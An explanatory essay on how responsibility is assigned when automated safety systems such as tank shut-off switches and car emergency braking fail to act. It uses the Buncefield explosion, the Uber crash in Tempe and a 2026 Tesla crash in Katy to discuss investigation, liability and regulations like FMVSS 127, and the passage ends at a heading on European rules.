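# Responsibility when automated safety systems fail to intervene

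## What it means for an automated system to fail to intervene

An automated safety system monitors a process for danger and acts without waiting for a person, for example by closing a valve, applying a brake, sounding an alarm or cutting the power. A missed intervention occurs when the system fails to act, or acts too late, and timely action could have prevented or reduced harm. A false intervention is the opposite error, in which the system acts when there is no danger, such as braking for an obstacle that is not there. Responsibility for a missed intervention is usually hard to assign because more than one party could be responsible.

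In an invented case, a night supervisor at a fuel depot is filling a tank with petrol from a pipeline. The level gauge sticks, and the supervisor, who has four other tanks to watch, does not notice. A switch near the top of the tank has the sole function of closing the inlet valve if the petrol rises too far. The petrol reaches the switch, but the valve stays open. The tank overflows, the vapour ignites, and the fire badly burns a tanker driver.

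The supervisor was on duty and did not stop the flow. But a technician had tested the switch the week before, a contractor had installed it, and a manufacturer had written the instructions both used. The site manager knew the gauge kept sticking. Head office had turned down a request for a second switch, the directors had approved the budget, and a government inspector had passed the site. An inquiry could reasonably question any of them.

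In December 2005, a gauge stuck and a shut-off did not activate at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, England. About 300 tons of petrol spilled and exploded, injuring 43 people and leading to claims of more than £750 million, according to the High Court's civil judgment in *Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Total Downstream UK Plc & Ors* (2009). The regulators, the Competent Authority, recorded in *Buncefield* that one supervisor there had asked for a back-up switch.

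### Kinds of missed intervention

That the switch did nothing is compatible with at least six different stories, and the story determines whom to question first.

Sometimes no automated system intervenes because nobody installed one. If a tank never had a shut-off, for example, there is no device to examine, so an investigation has to question whoever chose the equipment and held the budget, and perhaps the regulator who accepted the choice. At Buncefield, the control-room screen displayed a red emergency stop button that nobody had connected, and several supervisors did not know this. A button like that may be worse than none, because people who believe it works have no reason to ask for a real one.

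**Someone switched it off.** The person who disabled the system has to explain why, as do whoever allowed it and whoever failed to replace it. In March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car, a Volvo, came with automatic emergency braking, which brakes without the driver when it predicts a collision. Uber had deactivated it without fully replacing it. The NTSB said in testimony prepared for the US Senate that this "removed a layer of safety redundancy".

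**The situation lay outside its operating conditions.** Operating conditions are the circumstances a system is designed to handle. Engineers who work on automated vehicles call them the "operational design domain". Suppose the depot moves the switch to a tank of lighter fuel, in which its float sinks. The switch is not defective, so whoever moved it is the person to question, unless the manufacturer never disclosed the limit. Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023) give a similar example involving software in *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*. Engineers train a car's sign recognition on a large public set of images, some of them wrongly labelled, and the car misses a stop sign. The people who compiled the images never meant them for safety-critical work, so the blame more plausibly belongs to the engineers who used them.

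An automated safety system can fail to intervene because of a hidden fault, which can go unnoticed for months if the system is normally idle. Engineers call the chance that a system will not work when needed its probability of failure on demand, and they keep it low with proof tests, which are periodic checks that reveal hidden faults. At Buncefield, testing could leave the safety switch disabled. A technician raised a lever on the switch to simulate a full tank, then had to return it to the horizontal and padlock it there, because the switch would not work if the lever dropped lower. The manufacturer had not told the installers what the padlock was for, and they left it off because they thought it was there to prevent tampering. Investigating a hidden fault therefore leads to the people who maintain, install and document the equipment.

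**A system may detect danger but fail to act because its designers programmed it to wait.** Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It never classified her correctly or predicted her path, and by the time it determined that a collision was imminent, its design ruled out emergency braking and left the response to the human operator. Meyer (2019) reported that this was meant to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", meaning false interventions. Because nothing has broken in such a case, questions about responsibility go to the people who chose the delay and those who approved it.

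**Someone overrode it.** An override is a human input that cancels or takes priority over what the automation would do. If the supervisor in the invented case held the inlet valve open to finish a delivery, that supervisor is the obvious person to question, though seldom the only one. Buncefield's supervisors sometimes let petrol rise past the high-level alarms because storage space was short. Their written procedures gave no guidance on when, if ever, that was acceptable.

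One accident can involve several kinds of failure to intervene. The Tempe car had one braking system that Uber had switched off and another that Uber had designed to hold back. Classifying each layer of protection separately is safer than giving the whole accident a single label.

### Four senses of responsibility

People who disagree about who was "responsible" often use the word in different senses. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

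Causal responsibility means being a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the only or the main one. Porter and colleagues define a cause as a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. For example, petrol flowing in, a shut-off switch that does not act and a supervisor who does not stop the flow are together enough for a spill. They would not be enough if the switch had worked, so its inaction is a cause. The supervisor's inaction is a cause for the same reason. Courts generally begin with the simpler but-for test, under which an omission is a cause if the harm would not have happened had someone performed the omitted act.

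Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties of a position. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams of humans and machines, puts it as a question: whose duty was it to do something about this? Watching the level is the supervisor's duty, and keeping the switch in working order is the technician's. A duty holder is a person or organisation that law or contract makes responsible for controlling a risk. Roles can be unfair, however. Porter and colleagues say that a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. At Buncefield, the supervisor had several tanks to fill and a screen that fully displayed only one at a time, so it is doubtful that the role was achievable.

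A person who helps cause an outcome is morally responsible for it only if they could have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen the outcome. They deserve blame only if they also fell short of a duty or of ordinary care for others. The technician who left the switch disabled helped cause the fire, but blame is hard to justify if nobody had explained the padlock and no competent technician would have guessed its purpose.

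Legal responsibility is liability to be punished or to pay compensation. It can fall on a party with little moral fault. Under vicarious liability, the depot company pays for its supervisor's negligence even if its directors did nothing wrong.

These senses are connected, but establishing one does not establish the others. Blame and liability normally require causation, but causation alone is never enough for either. People confuse causation with blame often enough that NHS England, which runs England's health service, advises its patient-safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" altogether, because readers take it as an accusation. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated. They seem right, because an investigator who cannot name causes will struggle to recommend remedies.

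### Why the machine does not answer

The switch had a task but no duty to perform it, and its only responsibility for the fire is as a cause. Machines lack legal personality, the status that allows a human being or a company to sue and be sued. The Law Commission of England and Wales explains in *AI and the Law* (2025) that nobody can therefore sue or prosecute an AI system, and a claimant or prosecutor has to find a person or company who can answer for it. Phillip Morgan, the lawyer who contributed the legal half of McDermid and Porter's *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?*, thinks that criminalising a car would make as much sense as criminalising a fridge-freezer. Porter and colleagues argue that a machine cannot be morally to blame either, because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does.

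This could change. The Law Commission mentioned legal personality for AI as a "perhaps radical" option, though it proposed no reform, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality*. California has moved the other way. Its *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill's author promised in the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) that it would "help ensure there is accountability". The law is fairly narrow. It removes one defence but creates no new duty, and defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. Some writers argue that machines that learn will cause harms for which nobody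 is responsible, but this problem doesn't arise with a float switch or a fixed braking rule.

### Four forums and their standards

A *safety investigation* aims to prevent the next accident. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the NTSB establishes the facts, determines one or more probable causes and recommends improvements. It does not investigate to determine anybody's "rights, liabilities, or blame". A probable cause therefore explains why an accident happened but does not decide legal liability. The investigation has no opposing parties and no courtroom standard of proof. US federal law keeps these findings out of civil trials. The pilots' association AOPA defends this rule in *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation*, arguing that an investigation lacks the safeguards that give every interested party a voice in court.

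A *regulator* decides whether a duty holder is controlling a risk as the law requires, and can do so before anyone is hurt. In Britain the usual test is whether the duty holder has made things safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". Ryan Conmy and colleagues explain that showing the risk is tolerable is not enough, because the duty holder should also adopt any practical and proportionate way to reduce it further, or justify leaving it out. A regulator would apply this test to whether the invented tank should have a second switch.

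A *civil court* decides who must compensate whom, on the balance of probabilities (whether a claim is more likely true than not). To win in negligence, the burned driver must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm within the scope of the duty. The defendant need not have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. Fire is a foreseeable risk of filling petrol tanks, even if nobody imagined a missing padlock. But if everyone took reasonable care, the negligence claim fails, and the driver must rely on a rule of strict liability, which requires no fault.

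A *criminal court* decides whether to punish. The prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and for most crimes this includes proving a state of mind such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. The court considers what a person knew, regardless of what the system had detected. Some regulatory offences do not require proof of a state of mind.

Buncefield went through all of this, and the regulators were also the investigators. The results in their report and in the Judicial Communications Office's *Summary of Commercial Court judgment* (2009) seem inconsistent at first.

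| Party | Regulators' report | Civil court, 2009 | Criminal court, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor on duty | Under pressure and short of information | Negligent, by the defendants' admission | Not among the five companies charged |
| Total, which ran the site | Head office gave too little engineering support | Liable for the supervisor's negligence and for head office's own | Pleaded guilty; fined £2.6 million |
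| Hertfordshire Oil Storage, the joint venture that was the site's legal operator | Board did not grasp its duties | Not shown to be responsible for the supervisor | Convicted of failing to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents; £1.45 million in all, including a pollution charge it admitted |
| Motherwell, the installer | Did not understand the padlock | In liquidation; took no part | Convicted; fined £1,000 |
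| TAV, the switch's maker | Flawed design, inadequate guidance | Settled during the trial | Convicted |

The joint venture had a board but no employees. The civil court had to decide who controlled how the supervisors worked, because that party is liable for their negligence. The board met for only two hours every six months, so it plainly did not have that control. The criminal charge concerned a duty that the major-hazard regulations placed on the site's operator, which the operator could not delegate. The lack of staff therefore helped the company in the civil case, but the regulators saw it as part of what the company had done wrong, and both conclusions can be correct.

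Other gaps in the table have procedural causes. A civil court rules on the disputes the parties bring, so once TAV, which made the switch, had settled, the judge had no reason to rule on its liability. Motherwell's £1,000 fine is a poor guide to its share in the disaster because the company had already gone into liquidation. Proceedings in one forum can also delay another, as when the regulators could not publish the full root causes until the prosecutions ended in 2010, more than four years after the explosion.

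The Tempe crash produced a similar spread. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road while she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (Wamsley) reports that the Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) reviewed the file "for a charging decision only" and found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Uber settled with Herzberg's family. *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud and Snow, 2023) reports that the operator, who had been charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. The prosecutor's decision not to charge Uber does not mean that a court found the company careful,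 or that it did nothing wrong. As Morgan points out, crime requires much greater fault than civil liability does, and the operator's own negligence would have given the family an easier way to obtain damages from Uber as her employer.

Whoever has to judge a missed intervention should first settle which forum's question is on the table, and then ask:

1. What did the system detect and do, and which kind of missed intervention was it?
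2. Did any law, regulation or standard require it to act?
3. What had its makers and owners led people to expect of it?
4. Was the miss within the rate of failure that such a system may tolerably have?
5. Would timely action have prevented or reduced the harm?
6. Who had both the duty and the practical power to prevent the inaction, and how should blame divide among them?
7. Was there a governance failure, in which those with authority over the risk failed to decide, assign, check or correct how it was controlled?

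## Finding out what the system detected and why it did not act

Investigators must reconstruct a missed intervention before they can judge it. The best evidence is usually a log that a company designed for its own engineers, and investigators must preserve it before anyone restarts, repairs or updates the machine. They also note which software version was running, because the manufacturer may soon replace it. They then align all their records on a single timeline, including sensor data, vehicle speed, video, alarms and phone use.

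A timeline of the incident helps investigators find whether the intervention failed at detection, classification, decision or actuation. Detection means that a sensor registered something. Classification means that the software assigned the object to a category, such as "pedestrian", which it may then use to predict where the object will go. Decision covers the rules that turn a prediction into a command, and actuation is the physical response of the brake or valve. A float switch goes almost directly from detection to actuation, while a self-driving car does much more processing in between. A failure at any stage looks the same to a bystander. Investigators also need to know which protective functions were on, and what the people involved were doing and could perceive.

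### The Uber crash in Tempe

The Tempe crash of March 2018 is a good case for learning the method, because Uber's test car recorded far more than an ordinary car does. Uber gave the NTSB data and video from the whole trip, including 39 minutes on public roads, and a playback of the sensor data. Investigators used these to work out what the software had done as the car approached Elaine Herzberg at about 44 mph.

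| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
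| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer possible; one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds; plan for a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

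The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the classification changed, the software treated Herzberg as a new object and discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore usually registered her as stationary or travelling along the neighbouring lane, even though she was walking steadily across the road.

The car detected her from about 350 feet away, but the system failed to classify her correctly, and the prediction that depended on that classification failed too. Investigators found no defect in the brakes and the system had reported no sensor failures, so actuation was not the problem. At the decision stage, the software did what Uber had designed it to do.

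Uber's design defined an emergency as a situation that called for deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or deceleration that increased faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The first limit is 0.71 g, roughly three quarters of what the police found the car could achieve on that road. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, a feature Uber called action suppression. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. If the danger remained, the software would brake up to its limits, but only if this would prevent the collision. If braking within those limits could not prevent it, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

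Under the limits Uber had set, the car could not have come to a full stop before impact, even without the one-second hold. Braking that builds up at 5 metres per second cubed takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds remained when the software recognised the emergency.

### The decisions behind the timeline

Every row of that table reflects a choice someone at Uber made. Engineers had not programmed the software to consider that a pedestrian might intend to cross away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. The software also discarded her history, which made the problem worse. Other people at Uber knew that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks. Trainers used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers,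 operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and the company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. That knowledge either did not reach the people who wrote the prediction rules or did not change their priorities.

Uber chose the one-second hold because it feared false interventions. The NTSB accepted that a brief hold "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development, where errors are normal. But it objected to Uber combining the braking delay with a rule against hard braking when a crash had become unavoidable. With both rules in place, the car needed other protection, and Uber had removed or weakened most of the protections available.

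The Volvo's own emergency braking is the clearest example. Uber and Volvo both considered it incompatible with Uber's software because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and Volvo had not designed the brake module to choose between competing commands. Volvo therefore let Uber set the factory system to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. By December 2018, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority, and the two systems ran together. Uber could have done this before testing on public roads at 45 mph.

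The operator also received no useful warning. The software gave no alert when the one-second hold began, and the alert that sounded 0.2 seconds before impact came too late to act on. Switching off the Volvo system had also disabled its collision warning. Uber designed its system on the assumption that the operator would already be watching the road, with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake.

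Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers seldom looked at the recordings. From these recordings, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash.

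She had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including one look that lasted 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet, which displayed the route and let her note unusual events. The tablet's log showed no interaction with her at that point, and a streaming company's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. The camera did not capture the phone, so it is an inference that she was watching the programme, but the direction of her gaze strongly supports it.

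Arizona had also made decisions about testing automated cars. A 2015 order by the governor allowed them on public roads if someone, inside or outside the car, could direct its movement when necessary. A new order, issued 17 days before the crash, required a written statement of compliance only from companies testing with nobody on board. Uber's cars always carried an operator, so the company filed nothing, and no state official had a safety plan to review. In its November 2019 report, the NTSB noted that other developers could still test in Arizona just as Uber had.

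### What each forum did with these facts

The NTSB's finding of probable cause focused on the operator's inattention. The agency had concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of measures against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. The NTSB traced all three to the company's safety culture. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

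The probable cause statement omits the one-second hold and the disconnected Volvo brakes, which the NTSB criticised in separate findings. Anyone who reads only the probable cause will learn that an operator was looking at a phone, but not that the car had tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds. Summaries like this reinforce the tendency to blame the nearest human. But in a concurring statement, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and criticised the operator, Herzberg, Uber and the federal road-safety regulator.

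Prosecutors had the narrower task of deciding whether they could prove that anyone had committed a crime. The Yavapai County Attorney's Office made its decision on Uber in March 2019, months before the NTSB published its full analysis of the braking design. Because the operator pleaded guilty in 2023, no jury weighed her inattention against the way Uber had designed and staffed the car.

Uber's settlement with Herzberg's family also meant that no judge in a civil case decided whether the design was negligent. The NTSB examined the braking design closely and in public, but its purpose was not to decide liability.

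### The Tesla crash in Katy

In Tempe, the software was driving and did not brake, but in a crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026, the driver appears to have overridden the software. A Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of a residential street and into a house, killing Martha Avila, who was 76. The driver told police that the car had been driving itself. He had been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which despite its name is driver assistance, meaning automation that steers, brakes or accelerates while a human driver remains responsible for watching the road.

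The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report dated 15 July, supports part of that account. The driver had engaged the system. But data from the car indicated that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and the car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed.

According to court records cited in ABC11's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), investigators alleged that the accelerator went all the way down within six seconds, that nobody touched the brake, and that the car had no mechanical fault. The driver said he had "passed out". Tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs. His phone contained searches such as "Tesla FSD too timid". Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* reports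 that prosecutors charged him on 1 July with manslaughter, which carries two to 20 years in prison. Avila's daughter and son-in-law are suing both him and Tesla.

If the pedal data are accurate, they rule out the simplest version of the driver's account, that the software accelerated towards the house by itself. They also make it much harder to blame the software for the speed, but they leave several other questions open.

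One open question is why the accelerator pedal went down. A full press with no braking fits a driver who wanted to go faster, but also one who mistook the accelerator for the brake or lost consciousness with a foot on the pedal. The medical tests make some causes of a blackout less likely but do not exclude every cause. The searches are evidence of impatience with the software, but a search made weeks earlier is weak evidence of what the driver intended that evening. The answer matters a good deal in the criminal case because manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness, a state of mind that a pedal sensor cannot measure.

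The override data also do not explain what the car's own protections did. The preliminary report does not state whether automatic emergency braking was available, whether the sensors registered the house, whether the software was still steering, or whether Tesla had designed the car so that a fully pressed accelerator overrides everything else. If Tesla did design it that way, investigators have to ask whether a car should deliver full power when the driver presses the accelerator near the end of a street. Tesla's engineers would have to answer that question regardless of what a court decides about the driver.

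Even the agreed facts need careful checking. Transport Topics (2026) reported that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, had said the system "wasn't engaged at the time of the crash". The post it quoted said that the driver "manually overrode" the system, which is closer to the NTSB's wording. The difference could matter in court, because a system that is off has no task to perform, whereas an overridden one may still be steering or monitoring. The sources also seem to disagree on a smaller point, the car's route. According to the court records, the car was due to turn left, but the NTSB describes a junction where traffic has to turn right. They may mean different junctions, and a full timeline should clear this up.

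The NTSB described its information about the crash as preliminary and said that it was still determining the probable cause. It does not appear to have published further findings by early December 2026. Some news coverage went further than the evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that the pedal data suggested the software was not to blame, which is a fair but slightly hurried reading. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* wrongly reported that the NTSB had found that the driver, not the software, caused the crash.

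Much can change between a preliminary report and a final one. The NTSB's preliminary report on the Tempe crash included the operator's statement that neither of her phones was in use until she called 911, but streaming records that emerged later contradicted her.

### How the evidence goes wrong

Some evidence disappears because nobody collects it in time. Uber's policy required operators to take a drug test after a crash, and a supervisor reached the scene in Tempe straight away, but nobody asked the operator to take one. A police specialist who examined her saw no grounds for testing, so the missing test probably made little difference, though in another case it might have been decisive.

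Other evidence is lost because recorders store so little. The Volvo's standard modules kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact. An investigator with only that data could have established speed and braking but would have missed nearly all of the operator's glances at the console. Fire and impact can also damage a recorder, though not always beyond repair. After a Tesla crashed near Spring, Texas, in April 2021, some people claimed that nobody had been in the driver's seat. The NTSB repaired the burned recorder with its manufacturer's help, and thevergetoday.pages.dev (2021) quotes the finding that both front seats were occupied and the driver had pressed the accelerator as far as 98.8 percent.

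Video can mislead even when it survives. In the Tempe footage, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. But investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see considerably better than the camera had. A police officer driving the same car slowly towards the site spotted a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet away.

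Manufacturers, who may be defendants, often hold the most important data. In Tempe, investigators could check Uber's figures for speed and movement against the Volvo's modules, and the two matched. They could not do the same for the software's classifications of Herzberg, because only Uber's system recorded them. Nothing suggests that Uber altered the data, which were damaging to the company, but the NTSB had to rely on Uber to supply them.

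In the Katy case, Tesla gave its interpretation first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Elluswamy posted the pedal position and speed on X three days after the crash. This was more than three weeks before the NTSB released its preliminary report, whose figures were consistent with his. But a company can publish accurate figures and still leave out relevant ones, and the passage the newspaper quoted didn't include what the car's sensors had registered ahead. Lawyers for Avila's family will need the complete log and any documentation required to interpret it.

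Investigators have the most difficulty when a log records the actions software took but not those it considered and suppressed. Uber's log included classifications, predicted paths and the one-second hold because its engineers wanted to study their own system. If it had recorded only brake commands, investigators would have found none before impact and could not have told whether the sensors had missed Herzberg, the software had misclassified her, or a rule had suppressed braking. Each explanation suggests that different people were responsible. The Volvo module that recorded driver-assistance activity was empty because Uber's system had switched those functions off. An investigator who did not know this might have concluded from the empty log that the Volvo system had been running and had detected no danger.

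Investigators can fill some of these gaps with tests. In the Spring case, the NTSB (2021) took an identical car to the crash site and found that its adaptive cruise control would engage there but its automatic steering would not. Such a test can rule out a function that was unavailable, but cannot prove that an available function was on. Rerunning the original software on saved sensor data can reveal a suppressed decision, if someone kept both. Investigators may still be unable to determine the exact timing. Even with Uber's detailed log, a slight communication delay left it unclear whether the car had begun its gradual slowdown before the operator took the wheel.

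Paper records can have the same gap as software logs. Uber told investigators that managers randomly checked videos of its operators, but it recorded only the checks that found a violation. It therefore could not document how often they did so, and a manager who never watched the videos would have left the same record as one who watched them and found nothing wrong.

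## Whether law or regulation required the system to act

When an automatic brake fails to come on, someone has broken the law only if they had a duty to make sure it would. English and American law rarely penalise people simply for doing nothing. A stranger who watches a child drown in a shallow pond has generally committed no crime and owes the parents no compensation, but a lifeguard can be liable because the lifeguard's job was to keep watch. A duty to act can also come from a statute, a contract, a close relationship such as a parent's, or having created or controlled the source of the danger.

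The rule mainly protects people who neither made nor operated the machine, such as an inspector who could have ordered a change and did not. English courts seldom make a public authority pay compensation merely for failing to use its powers. A driver who fails to brake cannot claim to be a bystander, because not braking is a way of driving badly. A company that sells a car whose brakes do not respond has also acted, by selling the car.

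For manufacturers and operators, the dispute is usually about how well the machine had to perform and who had to make sure it did.

### Regulations that require a car to brake

The most detailed duty of this kind in the United States is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in May 2024 for new cars and light trucks. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires these vehicles to have a collision warning and brakes that apply automatically when a crash is imminent. The automatic braking must work at any speed from about 6 to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and from about 6 to 45 mph for a pedestrian. The requirement is stricter in a set of track tests, where the car must not touch the target.

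| Target | Car's speed (km/h) | Top speed (mph) | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car, driver does not brake | 10–80 | 50 | Day |
| Stopped car, driver brakes moderately | 70–100 | 62 | Day |
| Car moving at 20 km/h, driver does not brake | 40–80 | 50 | Day |
| Car moving at 20 km/h, driver brakes moderately | 70–100 | 62 | Day |
| Car ahead that starts to brake, with or without driver braking | 50 or 80 | 50 | Day |
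| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 | 37 | Day and dark |
| Adult crossing quickly from the left | 10–60 | 37 | Day |
| Child emerging from behind parked cars | 10–50 | 31 | Day |
| Adult standing in the lane | 10–55 | 34 | Day and dark |
| Adult walking along the lane | 10–65 | 40 | Day and dark |

The tests use a dry, straight track in clear weather, so a car can pass them and still fail to brake for people on real roads. In the Tempe crash, Uber's car was travelling at about 71 km/h (44 mph), within the speed range where pedestrian braking would have to work. But the crossing tests stop at 60 km/h, and only the daylight tests have the dummy cross from the left, the side Elaine Herzberg came from. None of the dummies pushes a bicycle. A car that would have hit her could therefore pass every test, though its manufacturer would have to explain why if the brakes had not come on at all.

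The standard also limits false interventions, but it tests only two of the many situations that can cause sensor errors. The system must not add 0.25 g or more of braking when the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, or between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart.

Manufacturers may not fit a control that switches automatic braking off, except in police vehicles. They may let it switch off when the driver selects a towing mode or low-range four-wheel drive, or when another system on the vehicle would interfere with it. The last exception is worded loosely enough that it could plausibly cover interference like that between Uber's radar and Volvo's brakes. The system must also warn the driver of a fault or a blocked sensor and, in nearly all cases, return to its normal setting each time the car starts.

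As of early December 2026, no manufacturer has to comply yet, because the standard applies to vehicles built from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) amended the standard to clarify the warning signals and correct an error in one pedestrian test. NHTSA then postponed the amendments' effective date in a 2025 document with the same title. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, asked a federal appeals court to review the whole rule. The court put that case on hold in February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a commentary by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

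On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed moving the main deadline to 1 September 2031. The headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* suggests that the change is final, but the proposal is still open for public comment and the 2029 deadline remains law. The agency proposed the delay because 2025 models struggled in preliminary tests at high speed and in low light. Cathy Chase, who leads the road-safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" in the group's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). The group also found it odd that the same government department was speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking, as Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in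 New Cars*. The systems' failures at night are a reason to give engineers more time, but they also indicate how much the delay may harm pedestrians.

The United Nations equivalent, Regulation No. 152, applies in the European Union and Japan but not in the United States. EU law has required every new car to have automatic emergency braking for vehicles ahead since July 2024, and for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026. Regulation 152 is less strict than the American rule at high speed. It covers only speeds up to 60 km/h, and its tests take place in daylight. A car must stop short of a stationary vehicle from speeds up to about 40 km/h, but from 60 km/h it may hit the target at up to 35 km/h. Testers may accept failures in up to a tenth of the runs, an allowance the American rule lacks. Manufacturers may let drivers switch the system off until the next start if doing so takes at least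 two deliberate actions.

Neither regulation would have required the Tesla in Katy to override its driver. Regulation 152 allows a manufacturer to let the driver cancel the braking with a positive action, and gives flooring the accelerator as an example. In the American tests, the tester releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning, so no test covers a driver who keeps it down. The test targets are vehicles and pedestrians, so the tests also don't cover a crash into a house.

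The two regimes also differ in who checks the car. Under the UN system, a public authority approves each model before anyone can sell it. An American manufacturer certifies its own cars, and NHTSA may test them afterwards. If a model turns out never to have met the standard, a European investigator can therefore question the approval authority as well as the manufacturer.

### When a product that does nothing is defective

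Most safety devices are not covered by a rule as specific as FMVSS 127, and even a car that meets every rule can be defective. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm that a defective product causes, often without proof that anyone was careless. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its own design, such as a float switch with a cracked float. A design defect affects every unit, as when all the switches of one model stop working if someone leaves off the padlock. When software fails to intervene, the question is usually about its design, because every copy would have done the same.

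American courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in a reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Courts consider how likely and serious the harm is, what a safer design would cost, and what disadvantages it would have. Many states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. In California, a claimant may use either test, and under the risk-utility test the manufacturer must justify the design once the claimant shows that it caused the injury.

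The consumer-expectations test suits simple devices better than driving software. Jurors know what a smoke alarm should do in a kitchen fire without an engineer explaining it. Buyers may expect a car to brake for a pedestrian, but few have a clear idea of what it should do at 60 km/h in the dark when its sensors keep reclassifying that pedestrian.

The California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) shows the risk to a claimant of choosing the wrong test. Mallory Harcourt, who was eight months pregnant, left her key fob inside her four-day-old Tesla Model X. Her two-year-old son climbed in, put the car into gear and pressed the accelerator. The car pinned her against the garage wall, breaking her leg and pelvis. According to *Mother Says Tesla Model X Tried to Kill Her*, a news report of the case, she decided before trial to rely only on the consumer expectations test. Tesla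 replied that an ordinary consumer "has no idea" how the car should have performed once a toddler was at the controls.

The trial judge thought the claimant "may be right" that the car was defective but ended the case anyway, because ordinary users have no common assumptions about such a situation. The appeal court agreed. The ruling does not establish that the design was reasonable, since nobody weighed its risks against its benefits. A claimant with a similar case would benefit from bringing engineering evidence and arguing risk-utility too.

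### The new European rules

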